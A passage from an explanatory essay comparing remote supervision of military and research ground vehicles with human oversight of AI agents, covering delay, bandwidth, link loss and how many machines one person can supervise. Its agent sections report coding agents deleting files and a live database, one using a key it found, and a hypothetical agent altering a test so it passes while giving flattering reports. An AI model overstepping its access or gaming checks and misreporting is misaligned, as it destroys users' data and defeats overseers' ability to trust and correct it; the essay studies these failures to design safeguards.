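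The predictor helped those drivers too. Its basic version recovered 15% of the time they had lost to delay, and the version with a steering model recovered 47%. It also recovered just under half of the lost accuracy, measured on a logarithmic scale. Producing the predicted view was easier in the simulation than it would be on a real truck, because the computer could draw a perfect view from the truck's predicted position. A real system would have to construct that view from an old image.

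Varying delays are often harder to handle than constant ones. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues found no significant difference, but their delays varied by less than 10% of the average, and some earlier experiments with more variation did find a significant difference.

Sliding or zooming an old picture can't show a car that has pulled out since the camera took it. A model that generates video could in principle also predict how other traffic will move. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested five publicly available video models on simulated driving, with each model generating the next eight frames, about half a second of video. None was accurate, stable and fast enough at the same time, and one drifted towards a generic scene, which a driver might trust because it looks like a road. Khalil and Kwon didn't train the models on driving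 or optimise them for speed, so a specialised model might do better.

### Moving the fast loop onto the vehicle

Supervisory control deals with delay by having the vehicle steer itself while the operator sets goals. The goals also arrive late, but an instruction to drive to the top of a hill is usually still valid a second later, while a steering correction may not be. Sheridan notes that supervisory control doesn't need a predictive display to compensate for delay.

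In point-and-go control, a simple form of this, the operator picks a spot on the video and the vehicle drives there. Witus, Ellis and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving*, set up an experiment to compare point-and-go with remote driving over degraded links and on rough ground. They tried three ways for the vehicle to find the spot. One, visual dead reckoning, uses the camera to estimate how far the vehicle has moved since the operator chose the spot. The other two track the spot in the video and steer the vehicle towards it.

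Point-and-go also needs much less autonomy than the scout needs on the bridge trip. Witus, Hunt and Janicki demonstrated it on a PackBot, a small bomb-disposal robot, in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications* (2011). They used short-range goals that the robot could reach without advanced sensing or route planning.

The longer each command lasts, the less of the trip a vehicle spends waiting for the next one. A vehicle that moves for one second and then waits 0.9 seconds stands still for nearly half the trip. With the same wait but 30-second commands, the vehicle stands still for about 3% of the trip.

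But the operator has less control over what happens during those 30 seconds. Suppose the vehicle is heading for the chosen spot at 5 m/s when a dog runs in front of it. The operator, who is no longer steering, may take two seconds to notice and react. Adding the 0.9-second delay, the vehicle travels about 15 m before a stop command takes effect. The operator can cancel the rest of a long command but can't prevent a sudden accident, so the vehicle has to be able to stop by itself.

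Mars rovers are the extreme case, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. With a round trip of 20 minutes, even a rover moving at 4 cm/s travels 48 m before a response from Earth can reach it. Its operators plan a drive in advance and usually see the result after it has ended. If the wheels start to slip halfway, only the rover's own software can stop it in time.

Remote driving can have some of this protection while the operator keeps using a joystick. Witus, Hunt and Janicki's robot filtered the operator's joystick commands and limited the commanded rates according to the delay. It also made an emergency stop if the commands and the video got out of sync. These measures reduce the damage an operator can do by reacting to outdated video.

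### When the person is the slow part

An AI agent's messages usually reach its user in a fraction of a second, but the user may take much longer to respond. They have to notice the message, understand what the agent is doing, decide whether it is wrong and send an instruction. They may also be in a meeting or asleep.

Sheridan recounts that supervisory control turned out to have advantages even over a link with no delay, because a remote arm sometimes had to react faster than a distant person could to avoid a collision or a dropped object. The agent version of the distance formula is:

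actions taken before a response = action rate × human response time

In a hypothetical case, an agent performs one action every 5 seconds and its user takes 10 minutes to respond, so the agent takes 120 actions before the response arrives. A connection half a second faster would reduce that number by a tenth of an action. If the user responded in one minute, it would fall to 12.

An agent's actions vary more in their consequences than a vehicle's metres of travel. All 120 actions might be harmless file reads, or the first might delete a customer database. A more useful version of the formula would count only the actions that could do lasting harm. If one in 40 could, the user is exposed to three such actions. Even then, one command can affect thousands of files, so a few actions may do a lot of damage.

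### Damage before anyone could respond

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files in 2026 at an average of more than 460 per second. At that rate, someone who noticed after ten seconds and stopped it immediately would still have lost over 4,000 files.

Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a case that left even less time, in which an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup, and adds that the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key in the code and used it to reach the live database. Smith also reports that the backups were lost, which would mean the company lost its ordinary means of recovery in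 the same incident.

A user watching the screen would have had nine seconds to read the command, realise that it applied to the live database and stop it. Few people could do that reliably, and a user who took ten minutes to respond would have been far too late. Only a check before the command ran, or a key that couldn't delete the database, would have given dependable protection.

Backups are also the remedy in a July 2026 case. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer could restore only part of the data. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

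These are press reports and a blog post about individual failures, so they can't show how common the problem is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, including one for agents. Its count also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many runs went well. The individual cases do show that an agent can finish doing serious damage within seconds or minutes.

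Some damage builds up slowly enough for a person to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The losses were trivial, and because each sale lost little, a weekly check of the accounts could have caught the bad prices in time to correct them for later sales.

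Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act appear ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. They also think that existing arrangements for intermittent oversight don't equip regulators to intervene in an agent's actions when necessary. The formula shows part of the difficulty, because a person with full authority to stop an agent and a button that works immediately may still be unable to prevent an action that takes nine seconds.

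### Approval, veto or review

Approval, a veto window and review afterwards correspond to levels 5, 6 and 7 of the older scale. Each balances the time the agent spends waiting against the actions it can take before the user responds.

Suppose a job takes 240 actions of 5 seconds each, or 20 minutes in total. Six of the actions could do lasting harm, and the user always takes 10 minutes to respond.

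| Arrangement | Idle time | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before every action | 40 hours | No action runs without approval |
| Approval before the six risky actions | 1 hour | The other 234 actions run unchecked |
| A 30-second veto window before each risky action | 3 minutes | All six risky actions run before the user can object |
| Review afterwards | None | Up to 120 more actions follow a mistake |

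Requiring approval before every action is impractical here, since 20 minutes of work would take more than a working week. Requiring it only for the six risky actions is much more reasonable, if the designer has identified them correctly. The agent may also have other work to do while it waits, which would reduce the hour of idle time.

The veto window delays the job by three minutes without providing any protection. To be useful to this user, it would have to last more than 10 minutes, and the agent would then wait at least as long as if it had asked for approval. A 30-second window makes more sense for a vehicle whose operator is already watching a screen. This may be why the coding agents in the previous section have no veto window setting.

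A veto window looks better if response times vary. If the user answers half of all messages within a minute and the rest in two hours, an agent that needs approval for six actions would be idle for about six hours on average. With a one-minute veto window, it would wait at most six minutes, and the user could still stop about half of the bad actions. Missing the other half might be acceptable for an email newsletter that the company could correct the next day, but not for deleting a database.

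Reviewing an action afterwards only works if the user can still undo it when they respond. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a response after 10 minutes or a weekend is fast enough, but no response is fast enough if deletion is immediate and permanent. Extending the time in which an action can be undone is often easier than getting people to respond faster. For example, designers can hold outgoing messages for an hour or keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work. The user still has to check the result in time, and delayed deletion only helps if the agent can't shorten the delay.

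The rate limits on Witus, Hunt and Janicki's robot suggest another remedy. A program could limit how many files an agent deletes before a person has reviewed the earlier deletions, and set a lower limit when the user is away. With a limit of 20 files, the agent that deleted 48,000 would have stopped almost immediately. The limit has to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole folder. It can't prevent an action that is disastrous the first time, such as wiping a database, so actions like that still need approval or a ban.

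Predictive displays also have a counterpart in AI agents. Sheridan proposed that operators try a manoeuvre on a simulator, repeating it until they were satisfied, before committing the real machine. An agent can list the files that a command would delete, or run a database change on a copy. The user still has to read the result, but can see the effect of a mistake before it happens. This depends on the agent really working on the copy, and Antipov's report describes a failure to do so. It would be safer to give the agent no access to the live database until the user has approved the change.

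## How much the supervisor can see

Previewing the effect of a change helps only if the user can take in enough of the preview to find the mistake. UGV operators have a similar problem with pictures, because they can judge only what reaches their screens. The amount that reaches them is limited by bandwidth, which is how much information can pass between machine and supervisor per second.

### What has to cross the link

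A remote driver needs continuous video, but the steering commands sent back use almost no bandwidth. Under supervisory control, short reports and an occasional picture are enough, as on the bridge trip. In point-and-go control, a whole move may require only one picture from the vehicle and one spot chosen by the operator. An autonomous vehicle may send only short reports and alarms, plus the data its mission is to collect.

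Video needs by far the most bandwidth. Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Robot Interface*, a US Army review, give Sheridan's formula for it:

bandwidth = frame rate × resolution × grey scale

Frame rate is the number of pictures per second, resolution is the number of pixels in each picture, and grey scale is the number of bits that record each pixel's brightness. A small black-and-white camera with 640 × 480 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 10 frames per second produces about 25 megabits per second (Mbit/s). The table shows roughly what each mode would need, in kilobits per second (kbit/s), if compression made the pictures 50 times smaller.

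| Mode | What the vehicle sends in this example | Data rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote operation | Video at 10 frames per second | 490 kbit/s |
| Supervisory control | One picture every 10 seconds and a 100-byte report every second | 6 kbit/s |
| Autonomous operation | A 100-byte report every 10 seconds | 0.08 kbit/s |

Crews usually want a better picture than this. A colour camera recording 1,280 × 720 pixels at 30 frames per second would need about 13 Mbit/s after the same compression, and many vehicles carry several cameras. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian crews use, often gives them as little as 10 Mbit/s and poor video. Heavier compression would fit more pictures into the link but remove detail that a driver may need.

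*Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a National Research Council workshop summary, reports that ground vehicles need more detailed images than aircraft do, and lists lower data rates among the motives for autonomy. It also describes tests in which experimental army vehicles covered 600 km and drove themselves about 88% of the time. People stepped in for one to three minutes at a time. If they drove remotely, the link had to carry video for only about an eighth of the time, but nobody could choose when. A link sized for the average would be too small whenever a vehicle needed help. Vehicles are also likely to get stuck in woods and ruins, where radio links tend to be poor.

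### Driving through a keyhole

Even with a perfect link, a remote driver sees less than a driver in the vehicle. Researchers compare the view from a single camera to looking through a keyhole or a soda straw. This narrow view reduces the driver's situation awareness, the ability to notice what is around the vehicle, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next.

Chen and colleagues report that a narrow view makes it harder to judge the vehicle's speed, the time to a collision and the start of a sharp curve. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, a search robot got stuck on a metal rod in the rubble, and its operator couldn't tell why from the video. At Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, remote drivers mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground. Investigators believed this was a major cause of accidents there.

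A wider lens helps with turns and unfamiliar ground, but it spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene and distorts the edges. The scene also seems to move faster, so drivers tend to slow down, and some feel sick. *Study of the Effects of Lens Focal Length on Remote Driver Performance* (Glumm, Kilduff and Masley, 1992) compared three lenses for the US Army and found that a 6 mm lens offered a better compromise between width of view, resolution and distortion than a narrower 12 mm lens or a wider 3.5 mm one.

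Low frame rates mainly affect the perception of movement. Chen and colleagues cite one experimental team that recommends at least eight frames per second for driving a UGV remotely. Other researchers put the minimum at ten, because people are worse at judging speed and motion below that rate. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 1.25 m between frames at eight frames per second and 5 m at two. People working over a reduced link also had trouble keeping their bearings and identifying objects.

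Adding cameras doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jorge Rivero, who wrote *Networked for War*, operated a bomb disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. It had four cameras, but none showed clearly what its tracks were about to hit. Rivero once spent nearly 40 minutes inching it down a shallow ravine, stopping every few metres to switch between the pictures and work out the shape of the ground. Switching also strains memory, and Chen and colleagues warn that operators may miss changes in the scene that happen as they switch.

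In *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) combined the views instead. Their display shows a three-dimensional scene with a model of the robot and the obstacles its range sensors have found. The video appears in the same scene, facing the way the camera points. The operator sees the scene from slightly above and behind the robot.

In one experiment, people steered a robot through a maze with this display and with a conventional one that showed the information in separate windows. In simulation, 32 people using the combined display had 30 collisions, compared with 237 using the conventional one, and finished 15% faster. Another eight people drove a real robot among cardboard boxes from more than 700 m away. With the combined display, they had 6 collisions instead of 83 and took about half the time. The combined display also showed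 the effect of each command immediately, which hid the delay, so combining the information may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that arranging the data well can matter as much as sending more of it.

### When software chooses the picture

If a link loses half its capacity, the designer has to decide what to give up. A lower frame rate hides quick movements, a lower resolution hides small things such as a wire, and fewer shades of grey hide things in shadow. In each case, the operator can see that the picture is bad. But software that sends only what it has classified as important can leave something out of a display that still looks sharp.

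*Technologies for low-bandwidth high-latency unmanned ground vehicle control* (Pace, Cogan and colleagues, 2014) discusses this kind of selection. A robot can combine video, laser scans and other sensor data into a dense model of its surroundings, but the model is too large to send over a wireless link in real time. The robot therefore condenses it, and the operator drives using the condensed version. Pace and colleagues want a person involved because robots lack the understanding of context that many missions require. This makes it awkward to rely on software to select what the operator sees, since the operator is there to make up for software's limited ability to interpret the scene.

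On the bridge trip, the scout mistook tall grass for a wall. An operator could have corrected the mistake from a photograph, but not from an obstacle map, which would also have shown a wall. Missing a real hazard is more dangerous. Participants at the National Research Council's workshop reported that laser scanners had difficulty detecting holes, so an obstacle map could show a ditch as open ground.

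A vehicle can reduce this risk, using little data, by sending a detailed picture of any spot the operator asks about. But the operator needs a reason to ask. Sending an unprocessed picture at regular intervals would give them some chance of noticing an error they hadn't suspected.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Pace and colleagues write that remote control eventually breaks down as conditions get worse, and that losing communication completely can mean losing the vehicle. Distance, obstacles and jamming all weaken radio signals. Ground vehicles are particularly exposed to distance and obstacles because hills, buildings and trees get in the way. For Rivero's team, losing the line of sight to the robot was the most common cause of a failed mission. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

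The Uran-9, a Russian combat UGV the size of a small tank, had similar trouble. Its designers intended it to work up to 3 km from its operator. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference that during its trial in Syria the operator could control it from only 300 to 500 m away among low-rise buildings (Bendett, 2018, *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*). He said control failed 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

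If every failure lasted as long as those limits allow, the two long ones made up more than nine-tenths of the lost time, so the total of 19 failures is a poor measure of how serious they were. Bendett doesn't give the hours of operation, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. The source, a defence ministry researcher, had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon, but Bendett still qualifies the account with "if true". Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* also gives 19 losses of contact, possibly from the same original account. The vehicle had other serious faults, including a cannon that couldn't fire on the move, so better radios alone would not have made it useful.

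### Stop, retrace or continue

Designers have to decide in advance what a vehicle will do when it loses its link. Stopping is the simplest choice and works well on an empty test range, but it is dangerous on a level crossing or under fire. It can also make the loss permanent if the vehicle stops in a radio shadow.

Retracing the route takes the vehicle back towards a place where the link worked. *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, a patent assigned to the US government, describes a system that stores the operator's recent commands and issues them in reverse when the link breaks. This needs little intelligence, but wheels slip, so reversing the commands may not retrace the path exactly. A vehicle that stores its past positions can correct for slipping if it can still determine its location. With either method, the route back may now be blocked,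 and a short retreat won't restore the link if a jammer is affecting the whole area.

*When Good Comms Go Bad* describes what robots in a team can do instead of retracing their path. A robot that loses contact can climb a nearby slope, move into open space or head for the last known position of its nearest teammate. Climbing makes sense if a hill is blocking the signal, but if the cause is enemy jamming, climbing may expose the robot on the skyline.

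Continuing the mission suits a vehicle whose owner expects it to lose contact at times. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, part of the manual for a military drone, explains that the aircraft continues its planned mission by default because crews sometimes switch on a stealth setting that makes losing communication normal. But nobody can cancel the mission while contact is lost. If friendly troops move up to the bridge after the scout loses contact, its operator can't send it new instructions, which could be disastrous if the vehicle is armed.

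A timer can combine these behaviours. With losses like those reported for the Uran-9, a vehicle could stop, wait two minutes and then retrace its route. It would wait through all 17 short failures and start back only during a long one. Under fire, two minutes may be too long, so the right delay depends on where the vehicle is. The operator also needs to know the rule in order to know where to look for the vehicle.

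### Ukrainian ground robots under jamming

Ukraine has tested these choices on a much larger scale. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the country's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026. On most missions, they carried supplies or wounded soldiers. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still drive most of the robots remotely, which requires a constant control link.

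Designers built many early robots for a control range of 2 to 5 km, but Bidochko reports that supply and evacuation routes now run for 15 to 20 km and sometimes further. At a typical top speed of 15 km/h, a 20 km route takes at least 80 minutes each way. Crews switch between radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and relays carried by aircraft. If the video fails, the vehicle may be stranded in a crater or on an exposed road. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a robot without its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state.

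Satellite links avoid hills and tree lines but have other weaknesses. Bidochko reports that Starlink often can't carry continuous video from a combat robot, even without interference. The South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (July 2026) reports that Russia used jammers against the service. The jammers were aimed at aircraft far behind the front, but Bidochko notes that they also affect any ground robot on the same connection.

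The company or government that controls a link can also restrict it. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones with satellite terminals began losing their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. Ground robots are too slow for those limits to affect them directly, but a different restriction could. Russian forces have been cut off more completely. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* says that, without the service, soldiers have had to accompany many ground robots and steer them with handheld consoles. This account comes from the Ukrainian side, but if it is accurate, the soldiers again face the danger that the robots were supposed to spare them.

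Jammers can't affect a fibre-optic cable, and a cable works without a line of sight, as the US Marine Corps' remotely driven truck showed in the 1980s. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles Controlled Via Fiber Optic Cables Being Tested By Ukraine* (Altman, 2025) describes tests of seven vehicles controlled this way in spring 2025. Brave1, the government technology incubator which ran the tests, favoured fibre for one-way attacks and high-risk combat. It thought fibre less suitable for supply runs, because robots go back and forth along one route and their cables can interfere with each other. Cables also catch on rocks and plants, and RAND adds that a blast or shrapnel can cut them. By September 2026, Bidochko listed fibre among the links that crews regularly use.

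More autonomy would reduce the need for a link, but progress has been modest. Bidochko writes that most systems called autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. Developers are working on robots that can navigate without GPS, recognize hazards, and continue or return after losing contact. RAND points out that putting the computing for this on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complex, while putting it elsewhere brings back the dependence on a link.

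None of these sources counts how many robots Ukraine has lost because of a failed link. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes an officer who said that four out of five robots don't reach their destination in some conditions, but he blamed Russian drones and rough terrain. Communications seriously limit what the robots can do, but failed links may not cause most of the losses.

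### Reading as the narrow link

An ordinary internet connection can carry an agent's text far faster than anyone can read it. The narrow part of the channel is the reader. Suppose an agent writes 2,250 words a minute, including its reasoning, code and tool calls, and its user reads 250 words a minute. The calculation is simple:

share left unread = 1 − reading speed ÷ writing speed

After an hour, the agent has written 135,000 words and the user has read 15,000, or one-ninth. Reading the rest would take another eight hours. These speeds are only an illustration, and the user can safely skip a lot of the text, such as long files the agent has only opened. But checking code takes longer than reading prose, and at 50 words a minute the user would get through about 2% of the text.

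The user can limit how much they read in ways that resemble the cuts to a vehicle's video. Checking the text every few minutes is like watching at a low frame rate, and the user may miss a single command between checks. Reading one file closely is like looking through a narrow lens, and the user may miss how that file affects another. Reading a summary is like driving by a condensed map.

Plans, summaries, code differences and logs all compress an agent's work, in different ways.

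| Form | What it keeps | What the reader can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Changes the agent makes once it has started |
| Summary | The main results, in a few sentences | Anything the agent left out as unimportant |
| Code difference | Every line added or removed | Unchanged code that depends on those lines, and actions outside the files |
| Log | The recorded actions, in order | An important action among thousands of routine ones |

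A 300-word summary of that hour's work would be 450 times shorter than the original, and the user could read it in just over a minute. Even an honest summary would leave things out, and agents sometimes also give false or flattering reports.

Suppose the online shop's agent reports that it has fixed the double delivery charge and that all the tests pass. The code diff shows that it also changed the amount one test expects, and the log shows that this test had failed twice before the change. The new amount may be correct, or the agent may have altered the test to hide a fault. A programmer who reads only the summary won't know that the test was changed, and so has no reason to check.

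Experiments by Nielsen and colleagues suggest that related information should be displayed together. A review screen could show the altered test beside its earlier failures, and each claim in a summary could link to the actions behind it. The experiments involved steering robots, so someone would need to test whether code reviewers benefit in the same way.

The agent also shouldn't be the only one to decide what its user sees. The surrounding program handles every tool call, so it can show certain actions in full even if the agent's summary omits them. For the shop, these might include deletions, refunds, deployments and changes to tests. Like a vehicle's alarms, this list covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

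Random checks can find some of the others. A user who examines one action in nine, chosen at random, has an 11% chance of seeing a particular bad action. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to about 69%. Random checks are much better at finding repeated mistakes than a single disastrous command.

A user can also lose contact altogether, by closing a laptop or going to bed. The agent can then stop, go back or continue, as a vehicle can. Stopping halfway through a database change could leave the shop unable to take orders. Undoing the change could erase orders placed since it began, and continuing could spread a mistake to every account. If the agent makes the change in small steps that each leave the shop working, it can stop after any step and wait for the user.

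## How many vehicles or agents one person can supervise

An agent that stops to wait for its user can wait a long time if the user is busy with another agent. People run several machines at once because each one works alone part of the time, and an operator watching only one would waste that time. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. Roboticists have had a simple formula for it since the early 2000s, and much of the later research tries to explain why real operators manage fewer machines than the formula predicts.

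### The basic formula

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose a scout vehicle drives alone for 10 minutes on average, and its operator then needs 2 minutes to look at the picture, work out what is wrong and send new instructions. During those 10 minutes the operator can help five other vehicles for 2 minutes each, and get back to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise six vehicles:

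fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* also measures how much of the operator's attention one robot takes. Each vehicle here takes 2 minutes in every 12, or one-sixth. These shares are useful for planning mixed teams, and Crandall and colleagues use a related measure to work out which combinations are feasible. Two vehicles that each need a quarter of the operator's attention and three that each need a sixth would together take up all of it. So would a single vehicle that the operator has to steer continuously.

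The schedule for six vehicles works only if they request help one at a time, 2 minutes apart, and the operator responds immediately, but real vehicles get stuck at times that don't fit this pattern.

### Adding the time machines wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT), which is how long a machine in need of attention goes without it. UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, but the argument applies equally on the ground. People solve complex problems one at a time, so if two vehicles need help together, one has to queue. A vehicle also waits if its operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The new formula is:

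fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each scout vehicle waits 3 minutes for attention, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. The wait halves the operator's capacity without adding any work. Three vehicles would keep the operator busy for only 6 minutes in every 15. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

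One difficulty with the formula is that waiting time depends on the number of vehicles. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the wait. The table assumes that vehicles need help at random times, that the two durations vary randomly around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes, and that the operator notices every request immediately.

| Vehicles | Share of the operator's time needed | Average wait in the queue | Vehicles working, on average |
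| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 0.3 min | 1.6 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.3 min | 3.0 |
| 6 | 100% | 2.8 min | 4.0 |
| 8 | 133% | 5.2 min | 4.6 |

Even with a perfectly alert operator, each of six vehicles would wait almost 3 minutes per request. Increasing the fleet from two vehicles to four adds 1.4 working vehicles, while increasing it from six to eight adds only 0.6.

The second column is the operator's utilisation, or the share of working time that the vehicles would take up if none of them had to wait:

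utilisation = N × IT ÷ (NT + IT)

Cummings and Mitchell report that in several studies operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, an operator would reach 70% with 4.2 vehicles, so the practical limit would be four. Utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, is a crude measure because ten one-minute interruptions count the same as one ten-minute interruption, although the ten short ones are probably more tiring.

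The estimate for the same operator and vehicles is therefore six, four or three, depending on the formula, and six is probably too many in practice.

### Problems that nobody has noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated UAVs on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operator had to change the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. This occurred seven times in the quieter of two half-hour sessions and 13 times in the busier one.

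The researchers also tested four scheduling aids, with three operators using each. The first was a table of times and the second a timeline. The third highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This is called management by exception and corresponds to level 6 of the older scale.

Problems waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue and 264 seconds when the operator failed to notice them. In typical unnoticed cases, a UAV kept circling because its operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a dangerous area while its operator did nothing. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of total waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, even when the time operators spent solving problems is counted as waiting.

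Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the scheduling aid. The drop was smallest with management by exception, which left the operators with the least to do. The aid that highlighted busy periods worked badly. Operators kept adjusting the schedule to remove future bottlenecks, lost track of what the aircraft were doing and ended up with long queues.

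Three people per aid is too few to rank the aids confidently. The gap between 35 and 264 seconds is more convincing, and it suggests that designers should consider alarms before faster controls. Suppose half of the scout operator's 3 minutes of waiting came from unnoticed problems. An alarm that eliminated that half would raise fan-out from 3 to about 3.9, while halving interaction time would raise it only to 3.5.

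### Why measured neglect time was too long

Neglect time is harder to measure than it looks. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and recorded how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. These neglect times were much longer than those in actual use.

Videotapes of users showed why. When users saw a robot heading for a dead end, they redirected it before it got there. They often didn't trust a robot to get round small obstacles, so they gave it nearer goals than it could have handled. They also kept watching robots that were moving well, and the researchers had no good measure of how much of a robot's working time this took up.

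Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their formula became:

fan-out = AT ÷ IT

If a robot keeps working while its user deals with it, AT equals NT + IT and the formula gives the same answer as before. If the robot stands still during the interaction, AT equals NT and the answer is lower by one, because the formula no longer counts the robot the user is dealing with.

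The researchers tested the formula by holding races. Groups of eight people competed for prizes, because earlier volunteers had sometimes collected their pay without making much effort. Each person had 18 robots and had to find 10 targets in a maze where each area stayed dark until a robot reached it. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
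| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

All the robots had the same controls, so dividing activity time by fan-out should give roughly the same interaction time for each type, and it did in both races. A smaller screen, which made people scroll, raised the calculated interaction time by 25% to 46%. People using the planning robots could handle about one fewer on the smaller screen.

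Making the bouncing robots five times faster cut fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6, because a fast robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. The simulated robots never crashed or broke down, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. Fan-out also counted any robot in motion, so it is a poor measure of how well people supervised.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, account for trust by splitting neglect time into the time a robot can operate alone and the time its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted, and the new model was more accurate. A second study by the team, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in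 Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed this with a different test.

The scout vehicles show how it can hurt to overestimate or underestimate the time a vehicle can work alone. Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 10 minutes, but the operator thinks it can manage only 4. Returning to each one after 4 minutes leaves time for just three vehicles. If the operator instead assumes 16 minutes and supervises six vehicles on that schedule, each one works for 10 minutes and then stands idle for 6. On average, 3.3 vehicles are working when five could be. This example is simpler than Perkins and colleagues' model, but it suggests that showing operators how long a vehicle usually works alone could help as much as improving the vehicle.

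### Experiments with more robots

In several experiments, researchers have given people more robots and measured what they achieved. In one by Trouvain and Wolf, described in the Army review by Chen and colleagues, people inspected sites with two, four or eight ground robots. They completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. Even with four, robots spent more than twice as long waiting for an inspection as they did with two, and people had trouble keeping more than two active.

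In another experiment, Wang, Lewis and colleagues had participants search for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Participants found the most victims with 8 robots, but the effort they reported kept rising up to 12.

Adding robots can even make an operator perform worse. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) had 30 people look for insurgents and bombs in video from four or eight simulated ground robots. Of the 20 targets in each condition, people found about 15 with four robots and 12 with eight. Their score on questions about the mission also fell by nearly half with eight robots.

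The two search experiments seem to give conflicting results for eight robots, perhaps because unattended robots behaved differently in each. Wang and colleagues' robots went where people sent them, so a neglected robot mostly lost time. The *RoboLeader* robots followed planned routes from the start and could drive past a bomb while the operator was watching another screen.

Half of the people in the *RoboLeader* experiment had help from a software agent that proposed new routes when a road was blocked or a new search area came up. They finished their missions in an average of 20.7 minutes, compared with 23.8 for the others, but didn't find significantly more targets. They also opened the robots' video less often. The software took over route planning, but finding targets was still limited by how much video one person could look at.

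Supervising different kinds of vehicles also adds to the load. In *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions*, Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008) asked people to look for targets along a route using a UAV, a ground vehicle that mostly drove itself, a ground vehicle they had to drive remotely, or all three. People with all three found no more targets than those with the UAV or the self-driving ground vehicle alone, and were less likely to finish in time. According to the Army review, people with all three relied on the UAV and tended to ignore the self-driving ground vehicle, although it was just as effective.

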